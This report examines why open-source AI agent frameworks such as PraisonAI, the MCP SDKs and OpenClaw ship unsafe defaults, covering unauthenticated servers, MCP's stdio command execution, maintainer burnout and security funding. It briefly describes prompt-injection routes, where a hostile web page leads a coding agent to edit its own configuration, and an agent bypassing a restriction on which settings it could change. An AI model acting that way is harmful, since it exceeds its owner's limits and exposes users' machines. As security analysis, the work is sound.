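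The maintainers had already written a newer, safer command that listens only on loopback and can require a key, but they kept shipping the old server alongside it. OSV lists more than 300 affected releases, from version 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and a project that publishes that often has some time for maintenance. Turning the login on takes slightly more than changing one value, since the server also needs a token and the owner has to learn what it is, but OpenClaw's setup does this automatically. It seems more likely that nobody had reread the old file than that nobody had time to fix it.

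### What the scanner did

The Hacker News (2026) credits the security researcher Shmulik Cohen with finding the flaw. GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May. Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-44338* that three hours and 44 minutes later, a program identifying itself as CVE-Detector/1.0 requested the list of agents. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company that runs machines in several clouds to see how soon attacks follow an advisory.

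The scanner requested the list twice in under a minute and never tried to start a workflow. Clark interprets this as somebody cataloguing vulnerable servers for later use. That is plausible, but the requests are evidence only of probing, and Sysdig did not report any loss of money or data.

The interval also depends on the starting point. The scanner took about 75 hours if we count from 8 May, when the US National Vulnerability Database published the CVE. An owner who updates software once a month would have been too late in either case.

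Owners may not have had an update to install. The advisory names 4.6.34 as the fixed version, but according to Clark, 4.6.33 was the newest release on PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, when the advisory came out. A follow-up report dated 16 May also lists 4.6.33 as the newest. If both are right, careful owners had no fixed release for at least five days and had to shut the server down or shield it themselves.

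### The same problem in four places

The first fix was incomplete. The advisory had described the defaults of both the older server and the generator, but the generator kept producing servers with the login off until version 4.6.40, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026). The generator's flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2026-47393.

Two more reports followed on 18 June. GitLab's *GHSA-x8cv-xmq7-p8xp* (2026) describes another PraisonAI server that listened on every address and accepted callers with no token or an obviously wrong one. GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026) describes a PraisonAI version, released after both earlier fixes, in which the component that runs queued jobs also had no login.

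This is the best evidence in the PraisonAI case that a lack of resources explains the unsafe defaults. A paid engineer with a week to look for missing logins would probably have found all four, whereas the maintainers seem to have dealt with them as outsiders reported them. But a project that advertises its simplicity also has a reason to avoid logins, because they slow newcomers down.

### How MCP starts a tool on the user's computer

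An application can connect to an MCP tool server over a network, or it can start one on the same computer and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, a method called stdio. If a user wants an agent to search a local database, for example, the application's configuration contains a command that starts the database tool. The application passes this command to one of MCP's official software development kits, which exist for ten programming languages, and the kit has the operating system run it.

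The kit does not check the command. If the program is not an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but the program has already run. This is hard to avoid, because the kit must start a program to test whether it supports MCP.

When the owner of the computer writes the command, this is no different from starting any other program. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone else supply the command. For example, a website might let visitors add their own tools through a form, or a coding agent might edit its own configuration after reading a hostile web page. OX Security, a company that sells software for finding such weaknesses, found both. Its report *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published on 15 April 2026, says its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms. Ten entries in the report's table of affected products have CVE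 numbers, none of them for the official kits.

OX's headline figures are much less certain than its individual findings. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists 73 million downloads for MCP's official Python kit, 22 million for FastMCP, another kit, and 57 million for LiteLLM, which connects applications to many models. The sum is 152 million, close to OX's total of "150M+". Since FastMCP and LiteLLM build on the official kit, one installation may be counted twice, and the totals include automated repeat downloads, as they did for Log4j. OX's estimate of "up to" 200,000 vulnerable servers is 27 times the 7,374 it counted on the public internet. Even a public server is at risk only if a stranger can get a command into its configuration.

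### Anthropic's answer and the others

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January. OX's report quotes Anthropic's reply: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic has not published that sentence. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* (1 May) notes that the characterisation comes from OX, that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected", and that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

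Anthropic no longer owned MCP by January, having given it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in December 2025. OX still describes Anthropic as the maintainer and directs its criticism at the company. That criticism isn't misplaced, since Anthropic did answer for the project, but more than one company now has a say in changes to the protocol.

Other organisations that received OX's reports responded in different ways.

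| Software | Who is behind it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's MCP adapter | LangChain | Application authors must check untrusted input |
| FastMCP | Open-source project | Not a vulnerability; the specification works this way |
| Gemini CLI, a coding agent | Google | Known issue, no fix planned soon |
| Cursor, a code editor | Commercial company | By design; the user has to accept the change |
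| LangFlow | Owned by IBM | Acknowledged after 66 days |
| Upsonic, an agent framework | Open-source project | Added a warning |
| LiteLLM | Open-source project | Patched |

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists Amazon's AWS Labs, NVIDIA and GitHub Copilot among those that treated the behaviour as expected. flyingpenguin counts five of the replies as the same answer, but Google's is different because Google called the behaviour a "known issue", which concedes that it is wrong.

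### The case for leaving the check to applications

The local connection is meant to start programs. A kit receives the command as text, which doesn't show whether the application's developer wrote it or a visitor typed it into a form, but the application has that information. The MCP project takes this position in its security policy. According to Model Context Protocol, a summary of that policy, a local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", and the local connection "is not a sandbox".

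bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, gives flexibility as the core of the argument. A standard that anyone can use for any tool cannot easily limit which programs people start with it.

Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, argues that many familiar tools work the same way. Jupyter, which data scientists use to write and run code, has taken commands from very similar files since about 2015, and Git and the package manager npm also run commands from files. Hirschberg, whose company also sells security software, accepts that the affected applications had real bugs but calls the focus on Anthropic a marketing choice. He thinks the important difference between tools is how strong their approval step is. He ranks MCP in desktop programs such as Cursor and Claude Desktop in the middle, because they ask the user to approve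 each server and then need a restart. Some features of other developer tools run commands with no approval.

That ranking covers programs on a developer's own computer, but most of the products in OX's table have a web interface, where the person approving a command may be the attacker. The approval step is also part of Cursor and Claude Desktop, not the kit, so a developer who builds a website with the same kit starts without one.

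### The case for a check in the kit

Every project that builds on a shared library inherits its unsafe defaults, often without the project's developers noticing. Someone who adds MCP support to a chat application is thinking about tools and may not realise that input from a form field now reaches the operating system. Each project has to discover this and write its own protection, although this is what Varian calls a best-shot problem, in which the strongest single effort determines how well everyone is protected.

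Flowise, another visual tool for building agents, had done what Anthropic asks of developers by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got around this in one step because some of the permitted programs can start other programs. LangChain's filters for PALChain failed for much the same reason.

OX treats Flowise as proof that applications cannot carry this duty. But one of OX's own proposals, a list of allowed commands inside the official kits, could fail in the same way. A stricter version, which OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests, would have developers write out the permitted commands in advance and let users choose from them. This would hold up better, but it suits a website that offers six tools, not a code editor whose users want to install tools its makers have never heard of.

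OX also suggests a flag, much like LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code`, that a developer sets to accept that the kit may run arbitrary commands. OX's sample code sets the flag even though its command is fixed and harmless, presumably because the kit can't distinguish a fixed command from one supplied by a stranger. If so, nearly everyone who uses the local connection would have to set the flag, including the many developers who face no danger, and they would soon paste it in without thinking.

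By a rough calculation, the flag is still worth its cost. flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on MCP's kits or on projects built with them. If each needed 15 minutes to add the flag, the change would take 8,000 hours, or $400,000 at $50 an hour. If it prompted the owners of one in ten of the 7,374 public servers to add a proper check, each check would have to prevent about $540 of harm to cover the cost. A stolen set of passwords could easily cost a company more than that. The weakest assumption is the one in ten, because the developers most likely to stop and think about a flag are probably those who would have checked the command anyway.

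Hirschberg's preferred model is direnv, a small tool that loads settings for each folder. It requires the user to approve the exact contents of a settings file, and to approve them again after any edit. He points out that older tools were designed on the assumption that a person would review such files before anything ran, and that this fails with agents because a hostile web page can lead them to write the files themselves. Requiring approval after every edit would help with that, but not with a website where strangers fill in the form.

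### What has changed in MCP since January

The visible changes are mostly to documentation. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers updated the security policy after OX's first report to advise caution when using local servers. The policy summary now also makes anyone who runs a local server with reduced permissions responsible for isolating it. Because the CVE rules make an exception for well-documented defaults, these additions protect the project as well as inform its users.

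The MCP project also has a Security Interest Group, whose subjects include process isolation for local servers. Forkast reports that US security agencies, in guidance from May and June 2026, called the local connection a structural risk. As of VentureBeat's article in May, the patches had come from individual products, and the kits' default had not changed.

### Comparing defaults within one company

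Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA could all have paid for a different default, so even well-funded projects can keep one that critics call unsafe. Beyond that, PraisonAI and MCP are hard to compare because their defaults are so different. PraisonAI's server let in every caller, which is hard to defend, and its maintainers did not try. MCP's SDK runs the command it receives, and there is a reasonable defence for that. Anthropic might have fixed a missing login in a day, and a volunteer in charge of MCP might have given the same answer as Anthropic.

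Comparing two defaults chosen by the same organisation is more informative, because its budget is much the same for both. Anthropic's Claude Code requires the user's approval before risky steps, while the kits Anthropic wrote for other developers run commands without approval. Part of the difference is technical, because a kit has no screen on which to request approval. That technical explanation is weaker for LangChain. In 2024 it made developers set a flag before its own components would run Python, but in 2026 it declined to add any check to its MCP adapter. Both are libraries for developers, and the adapter could also have required a flag.

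LangChain had more money by the time it refused. But the CVEs of 2023 and 2024 were for LangChain's own packages, while those from OX's research were for applications built on MCP, so the maintainer's share of the harm (*s* in the model of the maintainer's decision) was higher in the earlier case. LangChain may also have thought the two cases were different, since PALChain always ran code that a model had written and the adapter usually runs a command that a developer chose.

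Resources seem to matter more once a project has accepted that something is wrong. PraisonAI's missing logins were found one after another, and of the ten products in OX's CVE table, only three had a patch in April and one had a warning. But money doesn't guarantee a quick response or a fix. IBM's LangFlow took 66 days to acknowledge the report it received, and Windsurf, a commercial code editor, was among the six products with neither a patch nor a warning.

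Both projects attracted attention because somebody found a problem in them. No advisory records the small frameworks that shipped with a login from the start, so nobody knows how many there are. To measure the effect of resources, a researcher would have to record the funding and defaults of a broad sample of frameworks, including those that have never had an incident.

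## The workload and pay of maintainers who handle security reports

Accepting a security report commits a maintainer to a fix and an advisory, and even a false report takes time to read and disprove. Since 2025, AI tools have made reports much quicker to write, and the people who check them are often unpaid. If overwork discourages maintainers from adding protections, a lack of resources could explain some unsafe defaults, even where the protections are easy to program.

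### What surveys show about pay and burnout

The best-known figures come from Tidelift, a company that pays some maintainers and sells services to businesses that use open-source software. Its mid-2024 survey of maintainers received 437 replies that passed its checks for quality and completeness, according to *Opinionated summary of Tidelift State of Open Source Maintainer report*. Tidelift (2024) reported that 60% of maintainers were unpaid. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that, in the same survey, 60% had quit or considered quitting and 43% said the work added to their stress.

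Maintainers counted as "unpaid" here may still have some income from the work. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* explains that Tidelift's question, at least in 2023, was whether people considered themselves unpaid hobbyists. In 2024, 25% of maintainers received donations through programmes such as GitHub Sponsors, 24% were paid by an employer and 19% by Tidelift itself. Those shares add up to 68%, although only 40% of respondents counted as paid. Either many people had several sources of income, or some who received small donations still called themselves unpaid.

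Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that in an earlier Tidelift survey, 22% of maintainers had quit maintaining one of their projects and 36% had considered it. The 22% would include someone who dropped a minor library but kept three others. Across both groups, 44% gave burnout as a reason, which is about a quarter of all respondents.

Participation in the survey was voluntary, and 30% of the 2024 respondents were Tidelift's own partners. If everyone with income from Tidelift counted as paid, 74% of the other respondents were unpaid, so the survey may well understate the share of maintainers who are unpaid.

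Response bias could make surveys understate or overstate burnout. Sanko, Tian and Guizani (2026), in *BurnRiSc*, point out that the most burnt-out contributors are the least likely to answer a survey, and that some have already left. But people with a grievance may be especially keen to answer. If 300 of 1,000 maintainers are burnt out, and a quarter of them reply along with half of the others, 18% of respondents will be burnt out. If the two response rates are swapped, the figure is 46%. Surveys like Tidelift's are good evidence that many maintainers are under strain, but they don't reliably measure the exact share.

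*Burnout in Open Source*, a 2025 report by the psychologist Miranda Heath, examines why open-source developers burn out. It describes developers who work a "double shift", with a paid job by day and an unpaid project at night, while some users insult them or demand new features. Heath interviewed seven developers and analysed 57 pieces of writing from the community, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. The software company Sentry funded the work through a campaign for companies to pay maintainers. A study of this kind can identify plausible causes, but it can't show how common each one is. Heath also cites a burnout rate of 73%, but that figure covers software developers in general.

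No survey appears to report the pay, hours or burnout of people who maintain agent frameworks. The CNCF, a foundation that hosts cloud software, published early results from a survey of 133 people on nearly 100 projects (CNCF, 2026). Respondents worried about the burden on reviewers, but the results cover the use of AI, not pay or burnout. OSI's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) describes a survey of more than 700 users of open-source software, not its maintainers.

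### curl after the end of its bug bounty

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. It is not an agent framework, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of handling security reports. Companies that buy support contracts pay for him and some colleagues to work on curl full time, so it has more resources than most volunteer projects.

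curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities. In 2025, fewer than 5% of the reports it received were legitimate, Stenberg estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. Many of the others were AI-written descriptions of flaws that did not exist. He wrote that they took "a serious mental toll" and sometimes a long time to disprove. In late January 2026 he announced the end of the bounty.

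Reports fell substantially in February, when curl also moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again* that curl would return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Reports then increased, and by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

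The team's workload grew as the reports improved. For every 100 reports in 2025, the team confirmed fewer than five vulnerabilities, leaving about 95 reports to reject or treat as ordinary bugs. In the same amount of time in spring 2026, it would have received 200 reports and confirmed about 31, leaving about 169.

In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg mentioned 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that security reports were taking up almost all his days. He typically works 50 hours a week on curl, but was working more than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

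The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had neglected. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no new company bought a contract. He concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected someone else to pay, or the free fixes to resume in August.

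Reports kept coming, and from 26 October curl required people to file those of low or medium severity in public so that more people could help with them. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the volume of reports was the only reason for the change, and admits that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The team has also raised its threshold for classifying a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability. Because it was overloaded, the partly paid team accepted a little more risk for its users, but none of these changes affected the program's default settings.

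### OpenClaw's 1,309 reports

From 10 January to 30 April 2026, GitHub counted 1,309 security advisories for OpenClaw, including private reports, or about 12 a day. According to OpenClaw, the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 unaccounted for.

Nobody has published how long these reports took. A reader commenting on Stenberg's post estimated that triage takes 30 to 90 minutes per report. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation gave Axios a range of two to eight hours. The table shows what different assumptions would imply.

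| Assumed time per report | Hours per week | Full-time workers, at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 41 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 165 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 660 | 17 |
| 30 minutes if invalid, 8 hours if published | 293 | 7 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because a valid report needs a fix and an advisory. On that assumption, invalid reports took only 8% of the time. Most of OpenClaw's maintainers have other jobs. However, companies including Tencent and NVIDIA have contributed staff time, and automated tools help sort the reports.

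The pace seems to have slowed since. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April, or about six a day. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 published by 15 May, which implies between four and five a day after 15 April. This fits Steinberger's statement that fewer reports were coming in, though advisories can be published long after the flaws are reported.

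### How a trust model saves work and a new protection adds it

Under OpenClaw's trust model, running commands on the owner's machine is expected behaviour, so its maintainers can reject any report that doesn't show a way past a boundary such as the sandbox. The project's security policy also lists common types of report that maintainers close without changing any code. One example is a report that an approved sender can tell the agent to write a file on the host computer, which OpenClaw treats as authorised.

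Such a policy can save a lot of time. If the 746 invalid reports took half an hour each, they took 373 hours. Accepting them all and spending eight hours on each would have taken 5,968 hours, equivalent to almost nine more full-time workers over the same period. This is an upper limit because many of those reports would have been wrong under any trust model. OpenClaw has not published how many it closed for each reason.

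A written policy can also prevent reports. Nesbitt (2026), in *not a security issue*, ran AI-assisted scanners on curl, whose policy lists sixteen kinds of problem that do not count as vulnerabilities. One scanner found a way to crash curl with a 150,000-line configuration file, but classed the crash as an ordinary bug because the policy excludes attacks that need control of the user's configuration. Nesbitt sees this as a benefit, and for curl it probably is. But if an agent framework's policy describes an unsafe default as expected behavior, the same kind of scanner would probably not report that default as a vulnerability.

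Adding a protection increases maintainers' workload because every way around it becomes a reportable flaw. OpenClaw's maintainers can call it expected behaviour when an agent without a sandbox deletes a personal file, but if the agent was in a sandbox that should have prevented the deletion, they have a vulnerability to fix. In one case, an agent could bypass a restriction on which settings it could change. According to OpenClaw's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), the maintainers kept the flaw's severity at high because the restriction was an explicit boundary between the model and the owner.

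Of the 470 advisories in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, 77 concerned the component that decides which commands may run and 39 concerned the container boundary. Together they make up about a quarter of the total, although a default installation runs commands without prompts and has the sandbox off. At eight hours each, the container advisories would have taken about 29 hours a week. A framework with no sandbox would have had no container advisories, so anyone who compared projects by counting advisories might think it was safer.

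This better explains why a project might never build a sandbox than why it would leave a finished one off. People can already report ways out of OpenClaw's sandbox, even though it is opt-in. Turning it on by default would make each of those flaws affect more users and bring in more complaints about blocked tasks, but the sandbox already exists. In the model of the maintainer's decision, the extra work would be part of *W*, the burden of supporting the safe default.

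### Worthless reports and credit for disclosure

Maintainers need a quick way to close reports. Of the 109 that GitHub listed as critical for OpenClaw, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95, or 87%, as invalid. They closed 54% of the other 1,200. Steinberger's examples include reports that describe no flaw, whatever the project's defaults, such as that someone who already has the login token can do harm, or that an optional mode labelled dangerous is unsafe.

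But many of the reports were sound. OpenClaw published 41% of them, well above curl's confirmation rate of 15–16%, though the two projects apply different standards. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) manually checked 358 public OpenClaw issues labelled as security-related and kept 180 as concrete reports.

Evidence from other projects is also mixed. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects, including some agent frameworks. Among reports that involved AI and had a clear verdict, the share that maintainers confirmed rose by about five percentage points a quarter. For reports of bugs that AI had discovered, the confirmed share was about 11 points lower than for comparable reports without known AI involvement, and 62% of these AI-discovered bug reports had no clear verdict. Maintainers also rejected 24% of AI-generated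 test cases meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5% of others.

Steinberger blames the way security research is rewarded. He calls each CVE against OpenClaw a "career trophy" and wants people who find and fix a flaw to get more credit than those who only report it. A high share of the reports marked critical are invalid, which fits his complaint, since an alarming report attracts more attention. But Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that AI tools also tend to score severity too high, so some reporters may have trusted the tool.

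curl's experience suggests that people will file reports in large numbers without being paid. It can't show whether they want recognition or just find reporting easy, because AI tools improved at about the same time as the bounty ended. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested fixes. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and treated another 36 as ordinary bugs. Some suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but Stenberg says that more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix.

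Maintainers get little credit for preventing harm. In *The pressure*, Stenberg says he envies projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then received enough money to hire several full-time engineers.

### Does exhaustion lead to unsafe defaults?

A maintainer's exhaustion can endanger users even when a project's defaults are safe. The maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, had written publicly about his limited energy and long-term mental health problems. Other accounts pressed him to bring in help, and he gradually gave a contributor using the name Jia Tan the power to publish releases. In 2024 that contributor released versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. A Microsoft engineer noticed it before it spread widely. Safer defaults would not have helped, because the attacker controlled the code itself.

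No known study shows that burnout causes unsafe defaults, or measures whether the two occur together across projects. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), a qualitative study of maintainers' accounts, links large numbers of AI-written contributions to burnout and withdrawal, but withdrawing from a project is different from weakening its settings. Heath says that exhausted maintainers miss security flaws and malicious contributors. That is plausible, especially after the xz backdoor, but she could not test it with interviews and texts.

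Steinberger started OpenClaw about two months before the count of reports begins, so the flood of reports was probably not the original reason for letting the agent run commands freely. It may have made him and his colleagues less willing to change the default later. To separate the effect of workload from a sincere belief in the default, a researcher would need to know whether projects become more likely to reject protections after reports surge.

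Researchers can't yet measure burnout well enough to include it in such a study. *BurnRiSc* is an attempt to estimate it from public GitHub activity, such as work at unusual hours and falling numbers of code changes. In a first test on 68 contributors, ten had publicly disclosed burnout, and six of them had persistently high risk scores 6 to 15 months earlier. Sanko and colleagues required three years of activity in a repository before scoring anyone. By that standard, nobody could be scored for their work on OpenClaw until November 2028.

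## What security funding has and has not changed

If maintainers leave protections off because they are overworked, paying for their time should change some defaults. Since 2023, companies, foundations and a German government agency have funded open-source security, and some of the money has reached OpenClaw and LangChain. Funded projects have reported better tests, faster releases and many fixed vulnerabilities, but hardly any safer defaults.

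### Log4j's default changed before the money arrived

Log4j's volunteers turned JNDI off by default in December 2021, in response to a security crisis. Tidelift began funding the project more than a year later, in January 2023, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency gave Grobmeier, Yazıcı and Karwasz a grant that September.

Karwasz credits this support mostly with improvements to testing and releases. In September 2023, 30–40% of test runs failed for no reason, and a build could take an hour. A year later, 8% of runs failed, and building and publishing together took about 30 minutes. The team had also added fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to find faults, and had automated three tasks that release managers used to do themselves: running the tests, building the website and signing the files.

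Reliable tests make a default easier to change because maintainers can quickly see what the change breaks. The grant may also have helped the team finish moving JNDI into a separate package, which is the closest any of these programmes has come to paying for a safer default. But that work began long before the grant, and Karwasz, who received part of the money, doesn't say how much of it the grant covered.

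### Ten thousand dollars and a three-week course

The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund combines money with training. It supported 71 projects in its first two sessions and 67 in its third, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026). In its fourth session, the fund spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects, including OpenClaw, LangChain and Deep Agents.

GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a funding scheme that pays each project $6,000 during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, six and 12 months in. The course covers secure coding, handling vulnerabilities and threat modelling (working out who might attack a program and how). GitHub links the payments to agreed goals and "verified security improvements".

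At $50 an hour, $10,000 pays for 200 hours of work, which is enough to write an emergency plan or search for missing logins, but probably not to build a sandbox for three operating systems. In *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub also promised $100,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The credits can pay for test machines, but not for someone to answer users' complaints about blocked files.

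By the end of the session, OpenClaw's maintainers had written an incident response plan, started using more of GitHub's security tools, and audited the scripts that build and test their code. Other participants described similar work. These measures help keep attackers like the one in the xz case out of the project's own code and accounts, but they don't limit what an agent can do on a user's computer. GitHub doesn't report a changed default in any of the 50 projects. Its evidence is mostly descriptions and quotations from participants, with no before-and-after measurements.

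### Paying to find flaws and paying to fix them

In March 2026 seven AI and cloud organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, two security programmes at the Linux Foundation. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, an average of roughly $285,000. Amazon's cloud division cites a safer way to publish Rust packages and fixes for critical vulnerabilities in Node.js and PyPI among the results.

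Since May 2026, Alpha-Omega has also paid for security engineers to work in communities such as Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. The engineers check reports before maintainers see them and help write fixes. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes the job as "not an audit or enforcement function", so an engineer could suggest a safer default but not require one.

Anthropic made a further commitment through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for defensive security work. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in usage credits, $2.5 million for the same two Linux Foundation programmes, and $1.5 million for Apache. If participants use all the credits, the credits will make up 96% of Anthropic's commitment. The Apache Software Foundation used its share, with $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, to start an initiative with a target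 of $10 million that will run for at least three years.

Credits make it cheaper to find flaws, but confirming a flaw, judging its severity and writing a patch that maintainers will accept still take much more effort than finding it, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits, a security company, watched an OpenAI model take less than a day to build a fuzzing system that would have taken an expert two to three weeks. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic, and some of the reports were probably recent.

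Some programmes now take on more of this work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, also supplies patches. In its first week, engineers proposed 64 code changes to 19 projects, and maintainers had merged 37 of them by the time Trail of Bits published its account.

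Such help starts with a flaw, and a default that works as its maintainers intended isn't usually counted as one. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that looked at settings more directly. It reports that Claude listed more than 17,000 configuration options in 25 widely used projects and found 162 risky combinations that the software accepted without a warning. Of these, 94 turned off a security control. In one 21-year-old example, a setting meant to delay a certificate check cancelled it.

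The same method could find forgotten defaults like PraisonAI's missing logins. It would add little for OpenClaw, whose maintainers have already documented that the sandbox is off by default.

### What OpenClaw received

OpenClaw has had far more help than a $10,000 grant. Steinberger wrote on his blog, steipete, in February 2026 that OpenAI already sponsored the project. *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* names six full-time engineers and four other employees. At an assumed $150,000 each, the engineers alone would cost $900,000 a year. That post and OpenClaw's earlier account of its security work list contributions from many organisations.

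| Contributor | Staff, computing or money |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A major donation, computing to run models, a security scanner, and Steinberger's own team |
| University of Michigan | The largest donation |
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers for security and stability |
| Red Hat | A dedicated team that includes a core maintainer |
| NVIDIA | Engineering time and security advice |
| Microsoft | Engineering work, including a Windows app |
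| Blacksmith | Machines for automated tests |
| Vercel, Cloudflare, Convex and GitHub | Infrastructure |

OpenClaw also received an audit from Trail of Bits under Patch the Planet. ClawBeat's AI-written summary of OpenClaw's September recap lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. In some, a permission did not carry over correctly from one step of an agent's task to the next. In others, OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on a different one, or a long-running task kept access that the owner had withdrawn.

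The maintainers fixed everything that needed action and released the fixes in version 2026.8.1 (OpenClaw 2.0) and a long-term support release. The auditors strengthened OpenClaw's existing boundaries, but version 2.0 still came with the sandbox off.

This is strong evidence that a general shortage of money or staff does not explain OpenClaw's default in late 2026. The maintainers could have assigned one of six engineers to work on a sandbox that doesn't require users to install Docker separately. They may have had more urgent work, but then the default would be a matter of priorities.

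### Three objections to funding

Some maintainers turn funding down. Grobmeier told GitHub that when he was offered money to pay Log4j's team, many members declined because of tax or because they already had jobs. Someone with a full-time job may have no time for more paid work. Funders can instead pay freelancers, as the Sovereign Tech Agency did with Karwasz, or hire outside engineers, as Alpha-Omega does. A maintainer still has to review their work, so this only reduces the burden. Grobmeier found training and contact with other maintainers as important as the money.

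Sponsors may also pay for features they want and neglect everyone else's safety. OpenClaw's experience partly supports this concern. Microsoft has built a workplace agent on OpenClaw, and Atlassian and other business partners pushed for better audit records, identity controls and password handling. These are real protections, but Steinberger acknowledges that most of OpenClaw's hardening was for shared installations. A company with its own security staff can enable the sandbox without help, and gains little if home users get it by default. A public funder with no product built on OpenClaw would have more reason to pay for that default.

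Critics can also point out that programmes choose projects that are already famous. GitHub invited OpenClaw because it was the fastest-growing project on the site, and it accepted LangChain after the company behind it had raised $160 million. Starting with popular software makes sense because the same repair protects more people. But LangChain hardly needed the $10,000, while PraisonAI's maintainers could have used it to look for all their missing logins at once. Open calls are one way to reach smaller projects, though maintainers still have to find time to write a proposal that will probably be rejected. In August 2026 NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation, announced grants for 60 of the 599 projects proposed, or about one in ten.

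### No study of funding and defaults

No study appears to have compared the defaults of funded and unfunded agent frameworks. *O$$ security* (Messieh, 2024) is the closest work, a proof of concept that looked for a correlation between open-source projects' funding and their security practices. A correlation can't show whether money improves security or well-run projects attract more money. Security practices are also different from defaults, and OpenClaw improved its practices without changing its sandbox default.

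A funder with too many good applicants could run a better test by choosing among them at random and recording every applicant's defaults before and after the grants. If 10% of unfunded projects and 30% of funded ones would adopt a safer default within a year, a study with about 60 projects in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NLnet funds that many in one round, but few of those projects are agent frameworks, so several funders would have to combine their applicants.

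### Paying for the default itself

A grant could pay directly for a safer default and hold back part of the money until the project ships it. Existing programmes already do some of what this would require. GitHub pays in instalments, and Alpha-Omega requires public monthly reports and an account of the project's security at the start and end of the grant. However, these conditions don't depend on what a new user gets after installing the software.

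The first expense would be a sandbox that works at installation. Claude Code's sandbox is a useful model because it uses Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, and bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, instead of Docker. InfoQ (2026) reports that the sandbox lets the agent write within its workspace and blocks network access by default. Anthropic added it after finding that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. A personal assistant would need looser rules that allow network access and make it simple to share folders during setup.

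The project would also have to move existing users to the new setup. An update could list the folders an agent has used recently, offer to share them with the agent, and let users keep their old setup if they prefer. Some things would still break, so the grant should pay people to answer questions for the first year.

The hours below are assumptions for a framework that runs on macOS, Linux and Windows. The rate is $100 an hour for experienced engineers and support staff.

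| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for macOS and Linux | 960 | $96,000 |
| Sandbox for Windows | 480 | $48,000 |
| Moving existing users | 240 | $24,000 |
| Support for one year | 1,040 | $104,000 |
| Independent testing | 80 | $8,000 |
| **Total** | **2,800** | **$280,000** |

A $280,000 grant would be close to Alpha-Omega's average and 28 times GitHub's. If the funder split the grant into instalments as GitHub does, it would pay 60%, or $168,000, while the project built the sandbox and moved users to it. It would pay another $56,000 when a stable release shipped with the sandbox on by default, and the last $56,000 a year later if that was still the default.

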